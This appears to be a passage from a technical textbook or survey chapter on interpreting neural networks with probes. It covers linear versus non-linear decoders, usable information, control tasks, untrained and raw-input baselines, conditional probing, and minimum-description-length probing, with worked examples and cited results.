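Sometimes a linear probe fails because the investigator has chosen the wrong variable to decode. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on move lists from the board game Othello. The network was never given the board or the rules, but after training on 20 million random games it almost always predicted a legal move. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%. On a network with random weights, the hidden-layer probes were wrong on about a quarter of the squares, so their low error on Othello-GPT depended on the network's training. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT had a non-linear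 representation of the board.

Nanda and colleagues probed the same network for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white. At one late layer, a linear probe for ownership was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a linear probe for colour and 98.7% for a non-linear probe for colour.

A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. For an occupied square, colour is therefore the XNOR of whether the disc is "mine" and whether Black is to move, and a linear readout cannot compute XNOR. The non-linear probe could compute it, so the probe's success did not reveal that the network had not. Ownership is also more useful than colour for predicting moves, because the rules are the same for both players.

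Nanda and colleagues supported their choice of labels by changing the activations. When they added the direction for "mine" or "yours" to flip a disc, the network's predictions mostly fitted the altered board, averaging 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes later work that found a linear representation of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the work to seven families of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5.

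This relabelling makes it hard to use linearity as an objective limit. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be called a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and they conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same. An investigator who relabels her variables until a linear probe succeeds has moved the non-linear step from the decoder into the labels. She needs a separate reason to prefer the new labels, such as the effect of editing the activations.

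### Linear readouts that succeed too easily

A linear readout can also be too powerful if the layer is wide. Suppose we replace the copying layer with 255 units, one for every non-empty group of the eight input bits, and each unit computes the AND of its group. A linear readout can now compute all 2^256 yes-or-no functions of the input. To get parity, for example, it adds the single bits, subtracts twice the ANDs of pairs, adds four times the ANDs of triples, and so on, doubling the weight and switching the sign each time. Nothing in this layer is specific to parity, since the same units support every other function equally well.

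Layers with random weights behave similarly. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) prove that a linear readout can recover almost any reasonably smooth variable from enough random non-linear features. They also used simulations to measure how many features this takes. Two hidden numbers determined the input to a small network, which never received the numbers directly. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained.

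The trained and untrained networks did differ when the researchers reversed the prediction and used a linear map to predict the activations from the two numbers. At a width of 1,024, the numbers accounted for about 20% of the variation in the untrained network's activations. In the network trained to make them linearly readable, they accounted for 78%, or 99% when training also penalised large weights. On this and related tests, six trained vision models had more linear structure than a random network but much less than a purely linear code would have.

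Kutluozen and colleagues note that these tests can only rule out a dominant linear code, because a network that faithfully stores a variable along a curve would also score low. The scores also don't show which variables a network uses, because the network could depend heavily on a variable that accounts for little of the overall variation. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, draw a similar distinction for arithmetic in language models. They could decode nearly every concept they tested, but the directions for different concepts overlapped substantially, so they test separately whether a geometric shape in the activations belongs to the concept in question and whether the model's output depends on it.

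### The case for the strongest possible decoder

Limiting the decoder to linear maps can hide codes that exist and reveal variables that nobody trained the network to compute, so an investigator might wonder whether to limit the decoder at all. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* for always using the most accurate probe available. They start from the common description of probing as measuring how much information a layer contains about a label.

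Information theory has a standard measure for this. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify the label T, and H(T | R) is the average number still needed by someone who knows the activations R. Their difference is the mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

The data processing inequality states that processing cannot increase this quantity. For any function c,

I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R).

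The reason is simple: anyone who has R can compute c(R), so c(R) cannot reveal anything about T that R does not.

Let S be the input to a network and R = f(S) the activations of some layer. The inequality gives I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). If f never gives two different inputs the same activations, then f has an inverse. The input is then also a function of the activations, so the inequality gives I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R) as well. The two quantities are therefore equal, which means the layer contains exactly as much information as the input about every possible label.

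Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT, a language model that produces a list of activations for each word of a sentence, keeps inputs distinct in this way. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved a version of this assumption for transformers that generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the network has smooth components and starts from random weights, then after any finite amount of ordinary training, different prompts give different activations with probability one. They also compared activations billions of times across six language models and found no collisions, and they recovered exact prompts from the activations of a layer. These results make the assumption look more realistic, although the proof does not cover networks that round their numbers coarsely, and BERT is a different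 kind of transformer.

This result undermines the usual reason for preferring simple probes. A probe's average error, measured in bits, equals H(T | R) plus a gap that is never negative. Subtracting the error from H(T) therefore never overstates the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest error gives the closest estimate. Restricting the choice to linear probes can only widen the gap. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether a probe has read the label from the activations or learned to compute it, because the activations contain the information either way. For the same reason, Pimentel and colleagues reject selectivity, which scores a probe by comparing its accuracy on real and random labels. They add that the number of layers is a poor measure of a probe's simplicity, since a network with one sufficiently wide hidden layer can represent practically any function.

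They accept the uncomfortable consequence that perfect probes would reveal facts about language and nothing about the network. In the copying network, the mutual information with parity is 1 bit in the input and in every layer, so it doesn't show where the computation happens.

Their own experiments show that even powerful probes fall short of perfect ones and measure only what a probe can learn to extract. They trained deep probes to find parts of speech in 11 languages, using either BERT's activations or fastText, which assigns each word a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. In English, the part-of-speech label had an entropy of 3.61 bits, and the probes left 0.23 bits of uncertainty with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In six languages, however, the estimated information about part of speech was slightly higher for fastText than for BERT. The true amount can't be higher, because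 a word's identity, and therefore its fastText numbers, can in principle be computed from BERT's activations. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the anomaly to limited training data.

They acknowledge that BERT may make information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction properly. The theorem doesn't settle whether BERT does this. No deterministic network can add information about parity to its input, so the claim that a network computes parity doesn't mean that it adds any. Sion (2026) says in *Before the Choice* that a recent probing study aims to find out how a model organises and perhaps uses the information it already has.

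### Information that a given decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition. They begin by fixing a class V of permitted decoders. Each decoder f in V receives the data x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every possible label y. Its penalty is −log₂ f[x](y) for the label that turns out to be correct, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. The remaining uncertainty, relative to V, is the lowest average penalty that decoders in the class can approach:

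H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)].

Usable information is the reduction in this penalty when the decoder receives X instead of nothing (∅):

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The class V must include decoders that ignore the data, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

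Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with encrypted messages. An encrypted text has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the original text, because unlimited computing power could recover one from the other. A reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from it, and decrypting it creates information she can use. A language model's activations can also contain information that is hard to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that even when activations uniquely determine the input, computing that input efficiently remains the hard part.

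For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label is x₁ XOR x₂. The two bits together determine the label, which has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information between the pair (x₁, x₂) and the label is 1 bit.

Now let V contain only linear decoders, which compute a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and convert it to a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A good decoder would give high scores to 01 and 10 and low scores to 00 and 11. But for any choice of weights, the scores of 01 and 10 have the same sum as the scores of 00 and 11, so improving the scores of some inputs worsens the scores of others by the same total. Starting from a score of 0, a change in the wrong direction raises the penalty more than an equal change in the right direction lowers it. The average penalty therefore never drops below 1 bit, the penalty for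 answering "50%" every time, and the linearly usable information is 0.

A linear readout with a threshold can still get three of the four inputs right by answering 1 unless both bits are 0. This 75% accuracy is compatible with zero usable information because usable information also depends on the readout's confidence, and one confident mistake would increase the loss more than the three correct answers would reduce it.

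Suppose the layer gains a third unit, which computes x₁ AND x₂. Then

x₁ XOR x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 2(x₁ AND x₂).

For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the right-hand side is 0, 1, 1 and 0. A linear decoder can now separate the two answers, and scaling up its weights brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. The linearly usable information has risen from 0 to 1 bit. The mutual information is still 1 bit, as the data processing inequality requires, because the new unit is a function of the other two.

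A layer can increase usable information only if it computes something that the decoders in V cannot. Composing the layer with any decoder that reads its output gives a decoder that reads its input and performs equally well. If V already contains all of these compositions, the layer cannot increase usable information. The AND unit increases it because no linear decoder can compute AND exactly.

But a rise does not show that the layer computed the label. In the example, the network computes the AND and the decoder does the addition and subtraction. The table shows how the credit for the computation changes with the class of decoders. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* connects each class with a hypothesis about how networks encode information: in individual units, linear subspaces, or arbitrary non-linear forms.

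| Units in the layer | Decoder reads one unit | Linear decoder | Any decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| x₁, x₂, x₁ AND x₂ | 0.31 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| x₁, x₂, x₁ XOR x₂ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Limiting the class also makes estimation easier. Mutual information is hard to estimate from samples when the data have many dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently simple class, an estimate of usable information has a guaranteed margin of error, which typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples.

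The definition can also express the comparison between decoders with and without the activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional form, which measures what a representation adds for a decoder that already has another variable. If that variable is the network's input, it measures how much the activations help beyond the input. This amount is 1 bit for the AND unit with linear decoders, and always 0 for the copying layer.

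### Letting the network's next component set the limit

Xu and colleagues do not specify which class an investigator should choose. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* argues that once analysts give up linearity, they have no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. In a 2022 paper, Pimentel and colleagues base the choice on the network's own architecture. Their architectural bottleneck principle says that a probe should have exactly the same architecture as the component that receives the activations, so that it estimates how much information that component could extract. If the component is a linear final layer, the probe is also linear.

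Pimentel and colleagues applied the rule to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word's activations draw on those of other words. Many researchers had suggested that heads rely on syntax. Pimentel and colleagues trained new heads as probes and read a sentence's syntax tree from them, treating the attention from one word to another as the probability of a grammatical link. They estimated that an English sentence contains an average of 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The probe could extract up to 28.0 bits from BERT, and up to 27.7 and 25.5 from the related models ALBERT and RoBERTa, but far less from an untrained transformer. A more restricted probe, modelled on earlier work, extracted only 23 bits, so researchers who had used such probes were probably underestimating what a real head could extract.

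A component may not extract all the information it could. Pimentel and colleagues examined BERT's own trained heads and found that none produced attention weights that closely resembled syntax trees. The heads might extract the structure jointly, and the researchers leave open whether BERT uses the information at all.

The principle makes the limit less arbitrary, because the network's designers fixed the architecture before the investigator began and she cannot adjust the limit to get the result she wants. It also works well for the onion code, since the network's output phase peels off one symbol at a time and a probe built the same way is allowed to do the same.

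But she still has to decide which component comes next, and in the copying network the result depends on that choice. If the component is everything after the first layer, a probe with the same architecture can compute parity, so the copying layer gets full credit for it. If it is the second layer alone, the probe can compute the XOR of bits 1 and 2, so that value counts as available one layer before the network computes it. If it is only the weighted sum at the start of the second layer, the probe is linear and can compute neither. Pimentel and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they say that a sufficiently expressive component should be able to extract all the relevant information.

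The principle therefore replaces an arbitrary choice of probe complexity with an arbitrary choice of component boundaries. This is still an improvement, because the architecture has only a few natural boundaries and the claim being tested can help to select one. An investigator can use a probe as large as the later layers to show that those layers could obtain a variable, but needs a much smaller probe to show that the network has already computed it.

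## Comparing against random labels, untrained networks and raw inputs

When a probe tags 97% of words correctly, the network may be responsible for most of that score or very little of it. To find out, an investigator can measure how far the score drops when she breaks the link between inputs and labels, undoes the network's training, or leaves the network out altogether. Each comparison estimates a different part of the score that shouldn't be credited to the network, and each can be misleading.

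### Random labels

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) mainly studies part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe reads a network's activations for a word and picks one of 45 tags, such as "adverb". Its control task uses the same words and tags but gives each distinct word one tag at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags. The word keeps that tag wherever it occurs, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. No network could have learned these tags during its own training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

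The score they propose is

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

They tried it on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. The probes with hidden layers are themselves small neural networks.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
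| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A large hidden layer raises the probe's accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than 20 points on the random ones. The probe's 97.3% on the real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it could have scored nearly as high by memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real tags and makes the probe much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, mostly didn't make them more selective.

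The larger probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe itself combined two separate signs, one that the word was plural and another that it was a name.

Random labels are still useful on current models. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which are the average difference between a model's activations when the prompt contains worked examples of a task and when it doesn't. Adding a function vector to the activations can make the model perform the task. To test whether the activations already held the answers in cases where the model's own output layer could not decode them, Nadaf trained probes with a hidden layer on 12 tasks and six models. When the task was to name an object's colour, the right colour was among the probe's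 ten best guesses 82% to 88% of the time on all six models. But identical probes trained on shuffled labels scored 88% to 99%. There are few common colours, so a probe that gives the ten most frequent ones for every object will nearly always include the right one. Nadaf therefore discarded all six results. On a different task, naming a word's first letter, Nadaf kept the result for one Gemma model because the probe scored 91% against 35% for its control.

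Nadaf tested every probe on inputs it had not seen in training, where memorised random labels don't help, so his control scores reflect guessing. Hewitt and Liang's control scores reflect memory, because most words in their test sentences also appear in the training sentences. Investigators who report selectivity should therefore say whether the control's training inputs recur in the test set. In five of the probing tasks in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), no word or word sequence appeared in both sets. The controls then did worse than a constant guess, so their scores were negative, and subtracting them made selectivity higher than the probe's actual score.

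In the same study, Wang and colleagues followed two Pythia language models through training and probed them for each word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree and its distance from the word it depends on. Selectivity was negative for both properties at all 19 checkpoints. The random labels depend only on the word's identity, which a linear probe can read easily, while the real labels depend on the rest of the sentence. But selectivity rose steadily during training, so the negative scores don't show that the models had learned nothing about these properties.

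Pimentel and colleagues object to the design for a related reason. The best possible model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for unfamiliar words, whereas real tagging depends on context, because "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions whether accuracy on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74% on random tags. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, although another of the paper's tests had ranked it the most selective. Even a probe that only memorises tags has to recognise the words, and the activations determine how easy that is. Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's control task in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) to test a measure that does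 not rely on accuracy.

The copying network reveals a more serious gap. Suppose the investigator's decoders can only XOR some of the eight copied bits and optionally flip the result. There are 512 such decoders, and one of them gives the parity of every input. If she assigns a random yes or no label to each of the 256 inputs, the best of the 512 will typically match only about 60% of these labels. Selectivity is then about 40 points, well above anything in the table, even though the first layer has computed nothing. Comparing against random labels therefore catches decoders that memorise, but not those that apply a short, regular rule.

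*Reasoning Theater* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from random labels than they can support. It uses probes to predict the final answer of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 from their activations. A linear probe was right 32% of the time, while an attention probe, which can weigh and combine activations from many positions in the text, was right 88% of the time. An identical attention probe trained on random labels stayed at chance, and the paper concludes that its probes read information out without doing extra computation. The control makes memorising an unlikely explanation, but the attention probe could still be assembling the answer from scattered pieces by some regular rule. The 56-point gap between the two probes makes that worth checking.

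### Untrained networks

In the second comparison, an investigator trains the same kind of probe on the activations of a network with the same architecture but random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging study that detected apparent activity in a dead fish, proposes making this comparison a formal hypothesis test for interpretability methods in general. It calls merely correcting for such artifacts a low bar.

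Some well-known methods give similar results on trained and untrained networks. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into many candidate features, and researchers often use a language model to explain each feature and score the explanation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that in many settings these scores were similar for trained Pythia models and for random ones. Hewitt and Liang had seen something similar with probes. They passed ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained recurrent network, and a linear probe on the result tagged 96.3% of words correctly, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. The probe on the trained layer was more selective, at 31.4 points against 20.6, so they argue that it relied less on recognising individual words.

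Random layers do well because a wide layer of non-linear units gives a linear readout a great many ways to divide up the inputs. Thomas Cover published the count in 1965. Take N inputs and a layer of n units, and suppose the activations are in general position, which means that no flat surface of dimension n − 1 passes through more than n of the N points. A linear readout with a threshold can then reproduce exactly

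2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, n)]

of the 2^N possible yes-or-no labellings, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one unit, for example, the inputs lie along a line, and the formula gives 2N, because the threshold can fall in N different places and either side can be the "yes" side.

Random weights and a smooth non-linear function put the 256 eight-bit inputs in general position with probability one. A linear readout can then fit about 2% of all labellings from 110 random units, half of them from 127 and about 99% from 145. From 255 units it can fit every labelling, including parity, although no unit was designed to compute anything. From the eight copied bits, it can fit only about 1.8 × 10¹³ of the 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ labellings. Cover's formula gives the number of labellings a readout can fit, but a readout that fits parity on known inputs may not predict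 it on new ones. When labels vary smoothly with the input, however, readouts of random features often predict well, as Kutluozen and colleagues found.

Engineers use this in reservoir computing. They feed data into a fixed network, the reservoir, which they usually leave untrained, and train only a simple readout of its states. They need the output to be right, regardless of how much of the computation the reservoir and the readout each do.

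In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained the input side as well. A transformer starts with an embedding, which turns each token and its position into a list of numbers, and ends with a linear map from activations to scores for the next token. Zhong and Andreas trained only the embedding and the final linear map, and froze everything in between at its random initial values. The networks had two layers, and the table gives their accuracy on test examples.

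| Task | Both maps trained, 1,024 units | Both maps trained, 16 units | Output map only, 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Looking up the value that follows a marker | 100% | 7.5% | 17.7% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 100% | 26.6% | 27.3% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% |

Training the output map alone, as in reservoir computing, was not enough to solve any of the four tasks. With both maps trained, the wide random transformers solved all four. On ten-digit addition, they beat a fully trained recurrent network of the same width, which scored 53%.

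The random layers must do all the combining of numbers, even though only the embedding and the output map were trained. The embedding handles each token separately, and the output map is a linear readout at the last position, so neither can compare one number with another. The random layers greatly reduce the computation that the two maps have to do, which is what Aaronson's test measures.

The random layers also don't behave like his waterfall, which yields any permutation under a suitable labelling. Zhong and Andreas tested whether transformers with 128 units could store a random table of 262,144 entries. Fully trained networks reproduced 81% of it, while random networks with trained maps reproduced less than 5%. The random networks also imitated another small transformer poorly once that transformer's width grew from 12 units to 32. Zhong and Andreas conclude that training the maps steers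 the activations into a small subspace where the random layers already perform the required computation. For modular addition, the random networks' trained embedding arranged the numbers in circles, as fully trained networks do.

The random layers combine the numbers, and the trained maps supply an encoding in which that combination amounts to addition. The experiment shows that success on these tasks doesn't imply that training built a mechanism in the middle layers. It isn't evidence against the claim that a network adds, because the random transformer with its trained maps does add. An untrained baseline therefore measures what training contributed, which can be much less than what the network computes.

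The result also depends on which parts stay untrained. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examines whether language models learn who did what to whom in a sentence. Its baseline keeps the transformer layers random but trains the token embeddings and the output head, much as Zhong and Andreas did. The baseline score therefore includes whatever the random layers can do with a good encoding, so a trained model has to beat a higher score than that of an entirely untrained network.

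This comparison can badly mislead an investigator studying the copying network. Random weights mix the eight bits, so her XOR decoder would usually do little better than chance on an untrained first layer, even after she rounded each activation to 0 or 1. On the trained layer, the decoder is always right. She would conclude that training taught the layer to compute parity, when it only taught the layer to copy the bits.

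### Raw inputs

The investigator can avoid that mistake by training the same kind of decoder on the network's input, where the XOR decoder works just as well.

For language models, the baseline is often a simple classifier that sees only the text. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes for moral content to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least 10 percentage points. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looks for activations that distinguish tests from real use, and compares its probes with classifiers that use only a prompt's length or its special tokens. Wang and colleagues probed for whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. Their probe reached 93% accuracy, against 67% for always guessing the more common answer. But a rule that looked only at the last word before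 the verb scored 85%, so it achieved about two thirds of the probe's improvement over guessing without using the network.

The baseline is an estimate and can be noisy. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tried to detect whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training by testing whether a probe could separate them from unseen questions. If the two sets date from different periods, a classifier that doesn't use the model can often separate them too, because topics and style change. Braun subtracted an estimate of this surface difference. When he re-estimated it on different random splits, the estimate varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the chance variation he was testing against. Accounting for that variation raised the p-value of his one significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

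Subtracting the raw-input score from the activation score also misleads when the activations and the input contain different parts of the answer. Suppose the task is to compute the parity of eight bits, the decoder may use six gates, and the layer has a single unit, which computes the XOR of bits 1 and 2. The decoder can't compute the parity from the input alone, because that takes seven gates. It can't compute it from the layer alone either, because six of the bits are missing. Both scores are 50%, so the difference is zero and the layer seems useless. But a decoder with access to both can use its six gates to combine the unit with bits 3 to 8, and it is always right.

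Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turned this idea into a general method. They train one probe on the baseline B joined to the activations R, and another on B joined to a row of zeros, and subtract the second score from the first. If the score is the average penalty in bits, the difference estimates the conditional form of usable information:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

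With conditional probing, activations no longer score lower for lacking information that the baseline supplies. In ELMo, with the word embeddings as the baseline, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap between the layers. In RoBERTa, plain subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already present in the word embeddings fades, while the information that depends on context persists much deeper. For named entities and sentiment, both methods gave the same pattern across layers.

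On the copying network, a linear probe with weights w on the input and v on the copy computes w·x + v·x = (w + v)·x. A probe on the input alone can compute the same function, so the conditional gain is zero. A small gain may still appear if training penalises large weights, because splitting a weight over two identical units lowers the penalty. Giving the baseline probe a second copy of the input in place of the zeros removes this advantage.

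A layer can do part of a computation and still have zero conditional gain. With linear probes, the conditional gain for parity is zero at the layer of four XORs and at the layer of two, and rises to 1 bit at the final layer.

A positive gain can also mislead. Hewitt and colleagues used only the embedding of the word in question as their baseline, so a layer could show a gain merely by copying information from neighbouring words. The copying layer would show one in the same way if the baseline contained only the first bit. The baseline has to include all the input that could have affected the activations to rule this out. Even with the full input as the baseline, a linear probe can gain a great deal from a wide layer of random units, and only the comparison with an untrained network shows that the gain didn't come from training.

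The table shows which kinds of false credit each comparison catches. The last row is the hardest case. A layer holds two XORs and the decoder combines them into the parity, but the network gets credit for all seven operations.

| Source of false credit | Random labels | Untrained network | Raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe memorises a label for each word | Yes, if words recur in the test set | Usually | Yes, if the baseline identifies the word |
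| The probe guesses the commonest labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The label follows from a surface feature, such as prompt length | No | Often | Yes, if the baseline includes that feature |
| The probe applies a regular rule, such as XOR, to a copy of the input | No | Not if random weights scramble the input | Yes |
| A wide random layer makes the label easy to read | Only if the probe fits random labels equally well | Yes | No |
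| The network computes part of the answer and the probe finishes it | No | No | No |

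## Measuring the decoder in bits

A probe that memorises thousands of labels can be as accurate as one that applies a simple rule. A control task helps to tell them apart, but it leaves the investigator with two scores to combine. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, by Voita and Titov, replaces accuracy with a single measure that also accounts for the probe's complexity. This measure is the codelength, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The smallest achievable codelength is the minimum description length, or MDL. Jorma Rissanen introduced the MDL principle in 1978 as a way to choose between statistical models. The best model is the one that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and to encode the data with it.

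### Paying for the labels and the probe

Alice has a list of n activations and their labels, and Bob has only the activations. If there are K possible labels and Alice ignores the activations, she needs n log₂ K bits to send Bob the labels. This method is called the uniform code. In Voita and Titov's main experiment, she would send one of 45 tags for each of 950,028 words, which takes about 5.2 million bits, or 5,200 kilobits.

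She could do much better if Bob had a copy of her trained probe. A label to which the probe gives probability p then costs −log₂ p bits, so a label with probability 1/2 costs one bit and a label with probability 1/8 costs three. The total for all the labels is

L(labels) = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the i-th list of activations and yᵢ its label. This is also the penalty that probes minimise in training.

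But Bob doesn't have the probe. If Alice could send it for free, she would train it to memorise every label, and the labels would then cost nothing. In a two-part code she therefore pays for the probe's weights θ as well:

L(two-part) = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Before sending the weights, Alice and Bob agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights, and on a precision ε for each weight. Sending m weights θ then takes −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits, so weights that are more likely under the prior take fewer bits.

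The probe in the main experiment has about two million weights. Sending them all at full precision, with 32 bits each, would take about 66,000 kilobits, more than 12 times as many as sending the tags without a probe.

### The variational code

Most weights don't need 32 bits, because the probe works equally well if they are slightly off. The variational code takes advantage of this by replacing each weight with a range of acceptable values, described by a second distribution β. The codelength is

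L(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where E is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β departs from the prior:

KL(β ‖ α) = E[log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ)].

Suppose the prior for a weight is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the probe needs a value of about 1, give or take 0.1, the weight takes 3.3 bits to describe. Narrowing the tolerance to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits. A weight that doesn't affect the probe's predictions can keep its prior distribution and takes no bits. Training minimises the total bits for the weights and the labels, so the probe becomes more precise only where the extra precision removes more bits from the labels than it adds to the weights.

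### The online code, worked by hand

Alice can also avoid sending any weights. In the online code, she and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting point and its training procedure. She sends a small first block of labels with the uniform code. Both of them train a probe on that block, and because they follow the same procedure, they get the same probe. Alice uses it to encode the next block, they both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂, …, t_S, with t_S = n, the codelength is

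L(online) = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θⱼ(labels tⱼ + 1 to tⱼ₊₁ | their activations),

where the sum runs over j from 1 to S − 1 and θⱼ is the probe trained on the first tⱼ examples. Voita and Titov began with 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the amount at each step.

Suppose the layer has one unit, whose activations on eight examples are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. For each activation value, the probe counts how often each label has occurred, adds one to both counts, and uses the resulting proportions as probabilities. Alice sends two labels, then two more, then four.

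Suppose first that every label equals its activation. After the first block, the probe has one example with activation 0, and its label is 0, so the probe gives label 0 a probability of 2/3 when the activation is 0 again. The same holds for label 1 and activation 1. After the second block, both probabilities are 3/4. For comparison, suppose instead that the labels are 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, which are unrelated to the activations.

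| Examples | Probability of each correct label, matching labels | Bits | Probability of each correct label, unrelated labels | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1/2 | 2.00 | 1/2 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2/3 | 1.17 | 1/3 | 3.17 |
| 5–8 | 3/4 | 1.66 | 1/2 | 4.00 |
| Total | | 4.83 | | 9.17 |

The uniform code takes 8 bits. The matching labels compress to 4.83 bits, while the unrelated ones take more than 8 because the probe's predictions briefly followed a spurious pattern.

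Alice never sends the probe, but it still adds to the length of her message, because early labels take more bits while the probe is learning. Voita and Titov estimate these extra bits by subtracting from the total the bits that the labels would take if Bob had the final probe from the start. After all eight matching labels, the probe gives each correct label a probability of 5/6, so the labels alone would take 2.10 bits and the probe accounts for the other 2.73. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the same quantity as the area between the learning curve and the loss at which it levels off, so it counts a model as simple if the model takes few examples to learn. The online code is a universal code, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains is designed to be nearly as short as the code from the best-fitting weights, even though nobody can identify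 those weights until all the labels are known.

### Part-of-speech tags from ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on the language model ELMo. They used a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which Hewitt and Liang had found to be unselective. The probe had to predict either real part-of-speech tags or the random tags of the control task. Each cell of the table gives the result for the real task first.

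| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Variational code, kilobits | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

In layer 1, the accuracies for real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits. With the variational code, a real tag takes an average of 0.09 bits and a random tag takes 0.49.

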